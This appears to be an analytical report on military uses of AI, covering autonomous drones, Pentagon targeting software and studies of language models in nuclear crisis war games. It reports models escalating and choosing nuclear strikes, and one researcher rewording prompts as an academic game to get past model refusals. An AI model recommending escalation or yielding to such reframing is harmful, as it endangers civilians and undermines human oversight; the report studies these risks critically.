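On June 25, the day Bloomberg's article appeared, the Pentagon announced a set of tools that makes this ambiguity more important. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, are supplying the technology, and three combatant commands are taking part. The announcement repeats that the network does not autonomously select or strike targets. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*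 reports that the first uses will include predictive targeting and that people will have "supervisory roles".

An analyst using Maven can start an analysis by looking at a map or asking a question. Agents that scan continuously can start one without the analyst, and the commander first learns of the truck when a list of options arrives. Arguably, this is already AI initiating an action under human monitoring, though the action is analysis and a person must still approve any attack.

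Supervising so many agents may be difficult. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that a Pentagon intelligence security official from outside the program called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge, and it adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. By May the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform had more than 60,000 agents, for jobs such as searching the US Code.

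The same article cites Vishal Sikka, a former executive at the software company SAP, who argues that language models must fail at tasks that need more computation than they can perform per token (a word or part of a word). This objection is weaker because an agent can work through a hard problem in more steps or pass it to ordinary software. A more realistic danger is that an agent makes a confident mistake and nobody traces it.

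### Which steps have people handed over?

The table sets Maven's functions against the six steps of the kill chain. It leaves out weapons that find and attack targets by themselves.

| Step | What the software does | What people do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Searches images and marks objects | Check the marks | Largely delegated |
| Fix | Labels and locates the object, and links it to other records | Confirm what it is | Shared |
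| Track | Helps follow the object from image to image | Judge whether it is still the same object | Shared |
| Target | Suggests targets and ranks weapons | Nominate, weigh the harm to civilians, approve or refuse | Proposals shared, approval human |
| Engage | Passes on the order | Give the order and fire | Human |
| Assess | Displays video and stores damage reports | Judge the damage | Mostly human |

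Machines now do most of the searching because there are too many images for people to review. The technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Machines may also have taken over some of the reporting. According to Tom's Hardware, Whitworth said that by June 2026 Maven would start sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", and that no people would take part in preparing or distributing it.

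The middle of the table is harder to judge from outside, because counts of users or targets don't show whether an analyst studies each yellow box or always clicks "accept".

Officially, people still approve targets. Newsmax reports that Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving them. In the 2024 speech that the NGA published, Whitworth said that consequential decisions in uncertain times "are best not left to machines". But General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps while it was finding targets for Ukraine, told Manson that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

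## When does the machine itself carry out the attack?

General Donahue predicted that all targeting would become automated. Systems that shoot down incoming missiles have long selected their targets automatically. Automation is newer in drones that attack vehicles and buildings, but software already steers many of them through the final seconds of an attack, and a few now choose their own targets.

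### Automatic defense against missiles and rockets

Since 1980, US Navy ships have carried the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, as a last defense against missiles. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it searches for objects heading toward the ship, fires at them, and corrects its aim by tracking its own bullets. A missile flying at 300 meters per second crosses the gun's effective range, about 1.5 kilometers, in five seconds, so a sailor who had to confirm each target would often be too late.

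Aegis, the radar and missile system on American cruisers and destroyers, gives a crew somewhat longer. A missile skimming the sea may come over the horizon about 25 kilometers away, which leaves 83 seconds at the same speed, or 28 if it flies three times as fast. Crews can write rules in advance about speed, height and direction, and choose whether Aegis fires by itself when a target matches them or waits for a person. On land, the US Army took a version of Phalanx to Iraq in 2005 to shoot down rockets and mortar shells. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each rocket will land and doesn't fire at those headed for open ground.

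Besides the short warning, other conditions were probably needed to make this acceptable. The intended targets have nobody inside, and few other things fly at a warship that fast and that low. The weapon also defends one place, and its crew is close enough to see what it is doing and switch it off. The Pentagon's 2023 directive exempts such supervised defenses from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, provided they target objects rather than people.

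These weapons have still hit friendly forces. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on an American frigate fired at a cloud of decoy material from the battleship *Missouri*, and four rounds hit the battleship. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Restricting a weapon to attacking missiles protects aircrews only if its radar and software can distinguish an aircraft from a missile.

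### Finishing an attack after the link is cut

The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine usually steers it by radio, using its camera feed. Both armies jam the front so heavily that many of these drones fail before reaching their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. One remedy is autonomy for the last stretch of the flight, which soldiers call "last-mile". The pilot marks a truck on the screen, and the software stores its image and follows the truck from frame to frame, even if it moves. If jamming or a hill then cuts the link, the software steers the drone the rest of the way.

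Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes a Ukrainian strike in November 2025 in which an operator selected what was probably a Russian tank, the drone lost its link, and the onboard guidance completed the attack. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) reports that drones like this still needed people to tell one target from another.

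Under the American directive, such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person chose the particular truck. But if a bus pulls up beside the truck after the link fails, the pilot can't see it or call off the attack. In tests that Ukraine's defense ministry ran in September 2026, drones had to lock on to a moving armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour takes 18 seconds to cover 500 meters, which is enough time for a bus to arrive.

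Most public evidence on hit rates comes from people selling the technology. According to Hindustan Times, the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law says its guidance module starts at $150, adds 10 to 20 percent to the price of a drone, and multiplies hit rates by two to five. The claim doesn't give the starting hit rate or describe the jamming the drones faced.

An army can still have a good reason to buy the module even if the maker has greatly exaggerated what it does. Suppose a $1,000 drone hits 20 percent of the time, so that each hit costs $5,000. Adding a $150 module lowers the cost per hit if the hit rate rises above 23 percent. If the rate doubles to 40 percent, the low end of the company's claim, each hit costs $2,875.

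Ukraine's defense ministry also said in September that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since January. The increase suggests that last-stretch guidance has become common. It doesn't show that accuracy improved, because the same increase could occur if ten times as many drones carried the software.

Some Ukrainian drones automate more than the final approach. UNIAN's *Ми створили монстра*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that Bumblebee drones had flown more than 1,000 combat missions from Ukrainian positions by the spring of 2025. Developers have automated functions in Ukraine's newer drones including takeoff, navigation to the attack area, target recognition and pursuit. But a drone that recognizes a tank can still leave the decision to attack it to a pilot.

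### Drones that look for their own targets

The V2U, a small Russian strike drone, can attack targets that no pilot has chosen. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reported in June that Russian forces were actively using the drone on the Sumy front, in northeastern Ukraine. Ukrainian military intelligence said its key feature was the ability to search for and select targets.

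Russia's V2U drone navigates by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, so it depends less on satellite navigation. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone*, a pilot could also take over early versions through a Ukrainian mobile network. Later versions seem to have lost that option. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio who now advises President Zelenskyy, wrote in September 2025 that he had examined his third V2U without a modem, and that the drone no longer had any communications channel. Telegraf's *Загроза майбутнього* (2026) quotes him saying that such drones could patrol a road or railway looking for targets, and that there had already been attacks on crowds at a market.

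The V2U can stay in the air for up to two hours at 60 to 100 kilometers an hour, according to Censor.NET's *Defence forces shot down Russian V2U UAV equipped with artificial intelligence*. Whoever launches it may therefore choose the search area long before the drone picks a target there, whereas a Phalanx crew is present when the gun fires.

Ukraine may have been the first to use such weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report of a 2024 test near Bakhmut, in which ten quadcopters flew toward the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose company made the drones, said they had no communications link and sent back no video. He also said the company had not repeated the trial. Small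 Wars Journal sensibly qualifies its account with "if true", since the main witness is the manufacturer.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on July 6, 2026, which Kramer described in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (New York Times, August 24, 2026). Russian operators programmed a small Molniya drone to fly to a particular gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Near the station, the drone's software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks that developers had trained it to recognize. The drone crashed into a wall instead, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

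Ukrainian investigators found that the drones in these attacks had cameras and Nvidia minicomputers but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drones, but it does not show who chose the target. A drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no operator either, and the same minicomputer can run ordinary guidance for the last stretch of a flight.

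Ukrainian officials said that the drone's computer was not encrypted, so specialists could read code showing which kinds of objects the drone would attack. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the make of the computer from photographs, but the account of the code comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Still, the physical evidence fits that account, and Kramer quotes an expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute who called the drone a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

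### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

In July 2026 CSIS wrote that no one had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning full autonomy on the drone itself. But the same article called the V2U fully autonomous and said Russia was already fielding such systems. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the article, then told the New York Times that the Zaporizhzhia attack would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians.

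These statements are compatible if "full autonomy" has two meanings. CSIS describes an ideal drone that is given a goal and works out everything else, including its route, its target and how to strike. CSIS thinks the V2U comes closest to this ideal but doesn't say what the drone lacks. The American directive uses a less demanding definition, which requires only that a weapon select and engage its own targets. A drone can do that even if people planned its route and gave it only one way to attack.

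| Weapon | What people choose | What the software chooses | Can people stop it? | Under the US directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Where and when to switch it on | Which incoming object to shoot | Yes | Autonomous, with supervision |
| Last-stretch drone | The particular vehicle | How to steer at the end | Only while the link works | Semi-autonomous |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | The gas station | Which object there to hit | No | Borderline |
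| V2U without a modem | Probably a search area | Which object to attack | No | Autonomous |

The Molniya is a borderline case because it is unclear what counts as the target. If the operators' target was the gas station, the drone resembles a missile fired at a chosen formation of tanks, which the directive treats as semi-autonomous. If the target was a propane tank, the software selected it. Salon calls the attack a "less comprehensive form" of autonomous targeting than the V2U's, while Hindustan Times says the operators designated no target at all. That goes a little far, since they chose the gas station. But they left the final choice to software looking for a type of object and had no way to correct it, so calling the drone autonomous seems reasonable.

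Russia has fielded autonomous weapons by the directive's standard, and Ukraine has at least tested them. These weapons still appear to be rare. Salon found no reliable estimate of how many drones use AI to recognize targets, navigate or guide themselves. Reports suggest that such drones are a small percentage of the millions both sides have deployed, and those that choose their own targets must be an even smaller share.

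### The American organizations

The Pentagon is setting up new organizations to buy and use unmanned systems in much larger numbers. In late 2025 it created the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, essentially the successor to Replicator, a Biden administration drone program. The fiscal year 2027 request would increase the group's budget about 240-fold, from $225.9 million to more than $54 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command*.

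The Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to bring these efforts under one four-star headquarters. Project Agincourt, a team Hegseth set up on September 30, 2026, has a year to prepare for the command while testing a faster procurement process. In a speech that day, Hegseth said the lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system that can adapt, rather than any one type of drone (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

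Vincent (2026) obtained the project's schedule, dated November 30, and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The schedule set deadlines of December 4 for sending guidance to the forces and telling the services to create robotics careers, December 31 for talks with Congress about the command's powers, and January 7 for nominating a commander. The command is due to reach an initial capability by October 1, 2027.

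Congress could disrupt that schedule. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorized by law. National Law Review disagrees, but adds that the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with its own budget line, but the House version of the annual defense bill does not include one. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the head of the House Armed Services Committee has cast doubt on the plan. If Congress does not legislate, the memo's fallback is for the defense secretary to delegate powers he already holds.

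Money may be the bigger problem. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) explains that nearly all of the group's new funding depends on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The command's start-up money is also to come from such a bill, according to Myers's *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (2026). By the end of November, Republicans did not expect the bill to pass before Democrats take control of both chambers in January (Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*).

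Some critics object to the design. According to an article republished by Common Dreams, most commands have a region or a function, whereas the Senate's version would be organized around a class of tools. In it, Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, calls this logic well-intentioned but probably counterproductive. He would rather give robots to the lowest levels of each service.

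The command's name also suggests more delegation than the plans contain. Its approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", with no mention of who selects targets. The Army's related list includes resupply boats and machines for clearing obstacles, and the Air Force calls its new uncrewed jets semi-autonomous.

Large drone purchases could still push the United States toward more delegation. CSIS estimates that in Ukraine, hitting one target with one small piloted drone takes three to six people. At that rate, 1,000 simultaneous attacks would take 3,000 to 6,000 people. A military that buys far more drones than it can crew will have to leave some unused or let software do more of the work.

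### Does jamming force the choice?

Jamming explains well why militaries let software guide a drone through the last stretch of an attack that a person has already chosen. It explains less well why they would let a drone choose its own target, because armies have other ways around jamming. Russia was the first to make large-scale use of drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which nobody can jam. It has also built mesh networks, in which drones relay one another's signals, and relied on them more after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorized Starlink terminals in February 2026. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes Russia using these networks for precision strikes as far away as Kyiv.

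Russia did not need a link in Zaporizhzhia, because a gas station does not move and an operator could have picked out one propane tank on a photograph before launch. Ukrainian officers believe that Russia was testing the system, which would be more useful against moving targets.

The alternatives have drawbacks. A cable has a limited length, and an enemy can detect the signals from a mesh network. Kramer notes that pilots have become prime targets. A drone without a link does not reveal its operator's location, so saving pilots' lives, as well as their time, is a reason to delegate even where the link works. Ukraine fights under the same jamming, and its defense ministry says a human decides whether to use AI guidance. But its former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukraine was testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently.

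The people who program a drone also decide what it does after losing its target. On December 2, 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance, as Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Kyiv has one system that disrupts satellite navigation and another that interferes with radio control, according to Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete* (2026), but neither can bring a drone down. Skuratov (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, summarizes a Financial Times article in which Beskrestnov said that a jammed drone on the standard program keeps looking for a target as long as it has fuel, while one on another program strikes anywhere.

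Both programs are dangerous over a city. The first also depends on automatic target recognition, which still makes a significant number of errors, according to Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute (UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026)). In the rule for delegation given earlier, *C* stood for the harm an error does, but officials may leave out harm to people they do not mind hurting. If Russian commanders count a wasted drone as a loss but not a wrecked apartment, they have little reason to load a program that abandons the attack.

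## What strategic analysis is being handed to AI?

AI that helps with staff work is now common in the Pentagon, though drones that choose their own targets are still rare. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, had more than 2 million users in one week of September 2026 (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026), up from 80,000 when it opened with Google's Gemini in December 2025 (Constantin, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, 2026). The platform has since added versions of ChatGPT and Grok, and about 3 million military and civilian staff have access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026).

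Like Maven's user totals, these counts don't separate strategic work from routine office work. Strategic analysis includes at least six jobs: summarizing reports, warning of an attack, estimating an adversary's intentions, drafting courses of action, running war games, and advising leaders. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have gone much further in using AI for some of these than for others.

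### Summaries and reports

Summarizing is the analytic work most widely handed to AI. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that thousands of analysts across the eighteen US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA chatbot that summarizes unclassified and commercially available material and answers follow-up questions. Pentagon officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Lawmakers rely on such reports to oversee the military, so an error in one could do more harm than an error in an office memo.

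The NGA, the satellite-imagery agency, had planned to start sending commanders fully machine-generated intelligence by June 2026. On June 16, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the agency's associate director for operations, said computer vision helps its analysts choose which images to look at, but he described the analysts as still working out what the images mean. MeriTalk's report on the speech, *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, doesn't mention any products made without people, so it doesn't establish whether the agency met its deadline.

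In 2025 the agency introduced a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products, according to Edwards (2026), in *Rear Adm. Michael Baker*. The disclosure helps a commander decide how much checking to do, but it doesn't show how often such products are wrong.

### Warning of an attack

To warn of attacks, analysts look for small changes that together might signal one, such as canceled leave or trucks leaving a depot. Computers are good at detecting such changes. In 2021 General Glen VanHerck, who then led US Northern Command, said AI could give leaders days of extra warning, for example by counting the cars in a parking lot and raising an alert when the number changed.

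The Soviet Union tried something similar in the 1980s. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing for a nuclear war and ordered a worldwide search for signs of a surprise attack. The KGB called the program RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

RYaN included a computer model. A 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which the US government declassified in 2015, says the model combined about 40,000 weighted items on military, economic and political strength to express Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet officials thought that a score of 60 would keep them safe from an American first strike, and that below 40 they would be dangerously inferior. The score for 1984 was 45.

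The model therefore measured relative strength, and officials treated the result as a measure of danger. In doing so, they assumed that the United States would attack if it became strong enough. No amount of data about steel production or missile numbers could test that assumption about American intentions.

People were also collecting evidence that fitted what headquarters expected. Headquarters told KGB officers to watch for lights on late in government buildings and for changes in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors give blood for free. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later published some of the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. According to Gordievsky, his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs anyway because headquarters had asked for them. Headquarters then took their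 reports as confirmation.

It is unclear how much weight the computer gave to such reports. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war in November 1983, when some Soviet forces raised their readiness during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. So RYaN is weak evidence that a computer can start a war, though it is better evidence that a warning system can produce a number that reflects its owners' fears. A language model could easily reflect those fears too if it summarized a hundred reports from officers who were all told to look for the same thing, unless someone told it how the reports came to be written.

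### Estimating intentions

The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the CIA had built a chatbot that imitates foreign presidents and prime ministers so that analysts can question it. Its usefulness depends on whether it responds like the particular leader it imitates or just like leaders in general.

An early experiment suggests how to test this. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts played a crisis game in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models simulated similar teams. In the game, an American carrier group meets a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and a new AI weapon then misfires and causes Chinese casualties. Each model played 80 games in each version of the test. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. That number fell to ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, the newest of the three.

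The researchers also changed the descriptions of the simulated players. Calling them pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what they did. The simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony", with little of the argument one would expect from six people in a crisis. These models are long obsolete, but anyone who relies on an AI to simulate a leader could take an afternoon to change the leader's described personality and check whether its decisions change.

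Newer models seem to tell opponents apart. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models' assessments of one another were distinct and mostly accurate. Claude's, for example, described GPT-5.2 as repeatedly threatening more than it carried out.

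Those pictures failed when the opponent changed its behavior. In one game, on what proved to be the last turn, Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's record of restraint and predicted an all-out conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 chose a wide campaign of nuclear strikes. Human analysts have often made the same kind of mistake, which is one reason surprise attacks work. Payne counts a second game as a similar failure, but this seems harsh, because Gemini predicted a nuclear threat and GPT-5.2 apparently chose a final nuclear warning, which a rule that simulates accidents then turned into all-out war.

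### Drafting plans and playing war games

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, chose the data company Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a project to bring AI agents into military planning and war games. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to be its first users, and Scale said people would always oversee the agents. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) gives an example of such work, in which a staff officer at European Command could feed a model data on Russian troop movements and ask it for ways to deter an attack.

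In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes that would, among other things, "enhance military decision making". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on documents The Intercept sued to get, reports that the companies' engineers and policy experts also agreed to take part in tabletop exercises with the military. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 has seven priority projects, including simulation tools and battlefield decision support (Abou-Elias and Hartung's *The Pentagon Is Going “AI First”*, 2026). These documents show what the Pentagon wants, but not how often commanders have adopted a plan that a model drafted.

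*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first experiments on what language models recommend in a crisis. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, each ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten simulations for each model from each of three starting points, or 150 in all.

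Actions received scores from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated later. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used them in about 7 percent of its actions.

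A model can score lower while acting more violently. In the same scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and took no violent actions, while Llama 2 averaged 4.4 but took about six violent actions per simulation and occasionally launched a nuclear attack. GPT-4 scored higher because it took roughly three times as many actions, and many small provocations add up.

In Payne's games two years later, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minor one to surrender. All-out nuclear war happened three times. The accident rule caused two of these wars, and Gemini chose the third deliberately. Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game that had no deadline, but it won 75 percent of games with one. Its median peak escalation also rose in games with a deadline,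 from nuclear posturing to just above the level of threatening a full strategic strike.

In a more recent test, the largest so far, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 151 scenarios in many variants, five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. Some of the researchers behind the paper, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, work for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon, though the results would do little to help sell it. In crisis scenarios the models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers and to threaten nuclear use in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

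The models were also inconsistent. When asked the same question about a crisis five times, they gave five matching answers only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of these questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines, which a good adviser would take into account, rather than bias.

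### How much do the games prove?

Three experiments tested GPT-5.2, with very different results. The third, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), tested nine models on the last move of a made-up contest.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Answer one multiple-choice question about a crisis | Less than 2% of answers |
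| Payne | Lead a country through a whole crisis | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move when a launch wins and the enemy can't retaliate | 100% of runs in English |

Counting by game instead of by answer explains part of the difference. A model with a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 28 percent of 16-turn games, the average length in Payne's tournament. The rest of the difference must come from the tasks. So none of these figures is a general rate at which GPT-5.2 recommends nuclear war, and headlines that report one as such are wrong.

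Critics can fairly call the scenarios artificial. In Payne's game, the side that escalates more gains territory, and a side with enough territory wins, so a cautious player is likely to lose even if caution would be wise in a real crisis. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and dramatic, so it is not very surprising that Gemini, playing that leader, wrote about the advantages of being unpredictable. Payne replies that the models took turns playing both leaders and kept their distinct styles. That is good evidence that the models differ, but the rules could still have raised the overall level of violence for all of them.

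Touchent's contest is even further from reality. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Those refusals may be the more realistic result, although a military customer may get a version that refuses less, and a planner who keeps getting refusals can reword the question as Touchent did.

What survives the complaint about artificiality is the comparison between versions of the same scenario. If only one detail changes and the advice changes with it, the detail probably made the difference, however silly the scenario. Touchent found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese when the two sides were evenly matched. In another scenario, Claude was already winning and had no need to launch. It did so in 40 percent of English runs, but in 93 percent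 after Touchent added an instruction to write out all its analysis in English. Few staff officers would guess that such a dull instruction could matter. (The evidence on deadlines is weaker, because Payne's games with deadlines also had different stories.)

Elbaum and Panter draw a more hopeful lesson from the models' sensitivity to wording. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to repeat part of the 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 percent. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, cut the score by up to 48 percent. Both changes were small, and the researchers conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

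Elbaum and Panter are right that an alarming result from a carelessly prompted model is weak evidence about a carefully prompted one. But if adding fewer than fifty words to a prompt can halve the escalation score, a different addition can presumably raise it, and an officer under pressure may write "we must not lose this" without meaning to change the advice. As they acknowledge, the experiment measured only escalation, not whether the simulated countries achieved their aims, so a leader could get a perfect score by surrendering. A more consistent model doesn't necessarily give better advice, either. Gemini was the most consistent model on Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

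None of the newer studies compares the models with people facing the same choices, so the results from Jensen and colleagues can't show whether generals would agree with one another more than 43 percent of the time. The experiments so far show only that a model's advice in a crisis can depend heavily on wording, language and chance, and that a planner who asks once won't see this variation.

### Advisers do not command

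The other common objection is that this matters little because a person makes the decision. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control any use of nuclear weapons. OpenAI told The Intercept that its agreement with the Pentagon rules out using its technology for "high-stakes automated decisions". Baker described AI agents supporting strategic planning as something for the future, although he already uses agents in his own work.

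Informal use by leaders is harder to track. In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, then the senior US Army commander in South Korea, told reporters he had been using a chatbot to help think through his decisions, a use that no procurement program had to approve.

Officers may also be less likely to over-trust AI than critics fear. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with civilians of similar age and education on a target identification task, with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. It found some evidence that the cadets had a better sense of AI's strengths and risks. But errors are much harder to catch in strategic estimates than in target identification, which has a right answer.

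A leader also chooses from the options that her staff give her. Jensen and colleagues saw how such a list can limit the choice in their own experiment, where the arms-control questions allowed only two answers, to cooperate or to refuse. When they repeated some of these questions with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which the original list had left out. If planning software gives a president a blockade, an air strike and doing nothing, she has to think of any other option herself, such as a private message to the other side.

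The wording of probabilities matters in a similar way. "There is a 20 percent chance of attack if we wait" and "waiting will probably work" can describe the same estimate but push a reader toward different decisions. The person asking can also shape the estimate without noticing. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike, DeepSeek's rate of choosing nuclear options rose by 8 percentage points. A worried staff officer might put the same thoughts in a prompt, and her boss would then receive her worry as the software's advice, much as the KGB's headquarters had its own worries reported back to it.

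AI may soon help decide who gets to read the analysis. In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Feinberg ordered a pilot of an AI system for classifying information. If it works, it will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the Pentagon's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now (Lawrence's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that automation could reduce errors but might also produce them faster. If the system classifies a report too highly, the report may never reach an ally or skeptical analyst who would have spotted a mistake in it.

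### One model in several offices

Governments keep several intelligence offices partly so that they can disagree. This works less well if the offices use the same AI model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack is 10 percent, and that each of three offices raises the alarm 80 percent of the time when an attack is coming and 20 percent of the time when it isn't. If the offices work independently and all three raise the alarm, the chance of an attack is about 88 percent. If all three are passing on one answer from one model, which the country's leader may not know, their alarms count as only one, and the chance is about 31 percent.

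In practice, offices that ask the same model the same question will often get different answers because of the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues measured. That could be even more confusing, since two offices might debate a difference that came from chance while neither notices an error that the model makes every time.

Using models from several companies, as GenAI.mil now allows, should help, but how much depends on the subject. Jensen and colleagues compared their eight models in pairs, and 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly in their patterns of answers on crisis escalation. Only five pairs differed significantly on how strongly to act against another country's nuclear program. None did on whether a country should seek its own nuclear weapons, because nearly every answer from every model was no. The models may well be right about that, but their agreement is much weaker evidence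 than agreement among eight independent analysts would be.

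## Does a person who approves a machine's recommendation still decide?

The Pentagon usually responds to worries about AI targeting by saying that a person approves the result. That person is deciding only if she would have refused a wrong recommendation; otherwise, the machine made the decision. The paperwork looks the same either way, so the test is how often reviewers catch the machine's mistakes.

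### How approval becomes a formality

Volume is the most obvious problem. If twenty people using Maven met the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Manson and Chang report in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* that US forces had struck 13,000 targets in Iran by April 6, which is about 342 a day over 38 days. The 1,000 targets struck on the first day average one every 86 seconds. These figures come from different settings, and none measures how long anyone spent on a review, so they show only the scale.

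Careful review is possible even at this scale. If an analyst spent two hours on each target, 342 targets would take 684 hours, which 57 analysts could cover in one twelve-hour shift. The 1,000 targets of the first day would have taken 167 analysts, or fewer if they had started a week earlier. A large command could probably find that many people. But the software's supporters present the small staff as one of its main benefits, and a commander who has just freed hundreds of analysts may not want to reassign them to checking the software.

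A reviewer also needs a separate source to check the recommendation against. If she reads the same database entry that the software used, she can confirm that the software copied it correctly, but she will miss any error in the entry itself. To find such an error, she needs a newer image or a colleague who knows the place, and getting either takes time.

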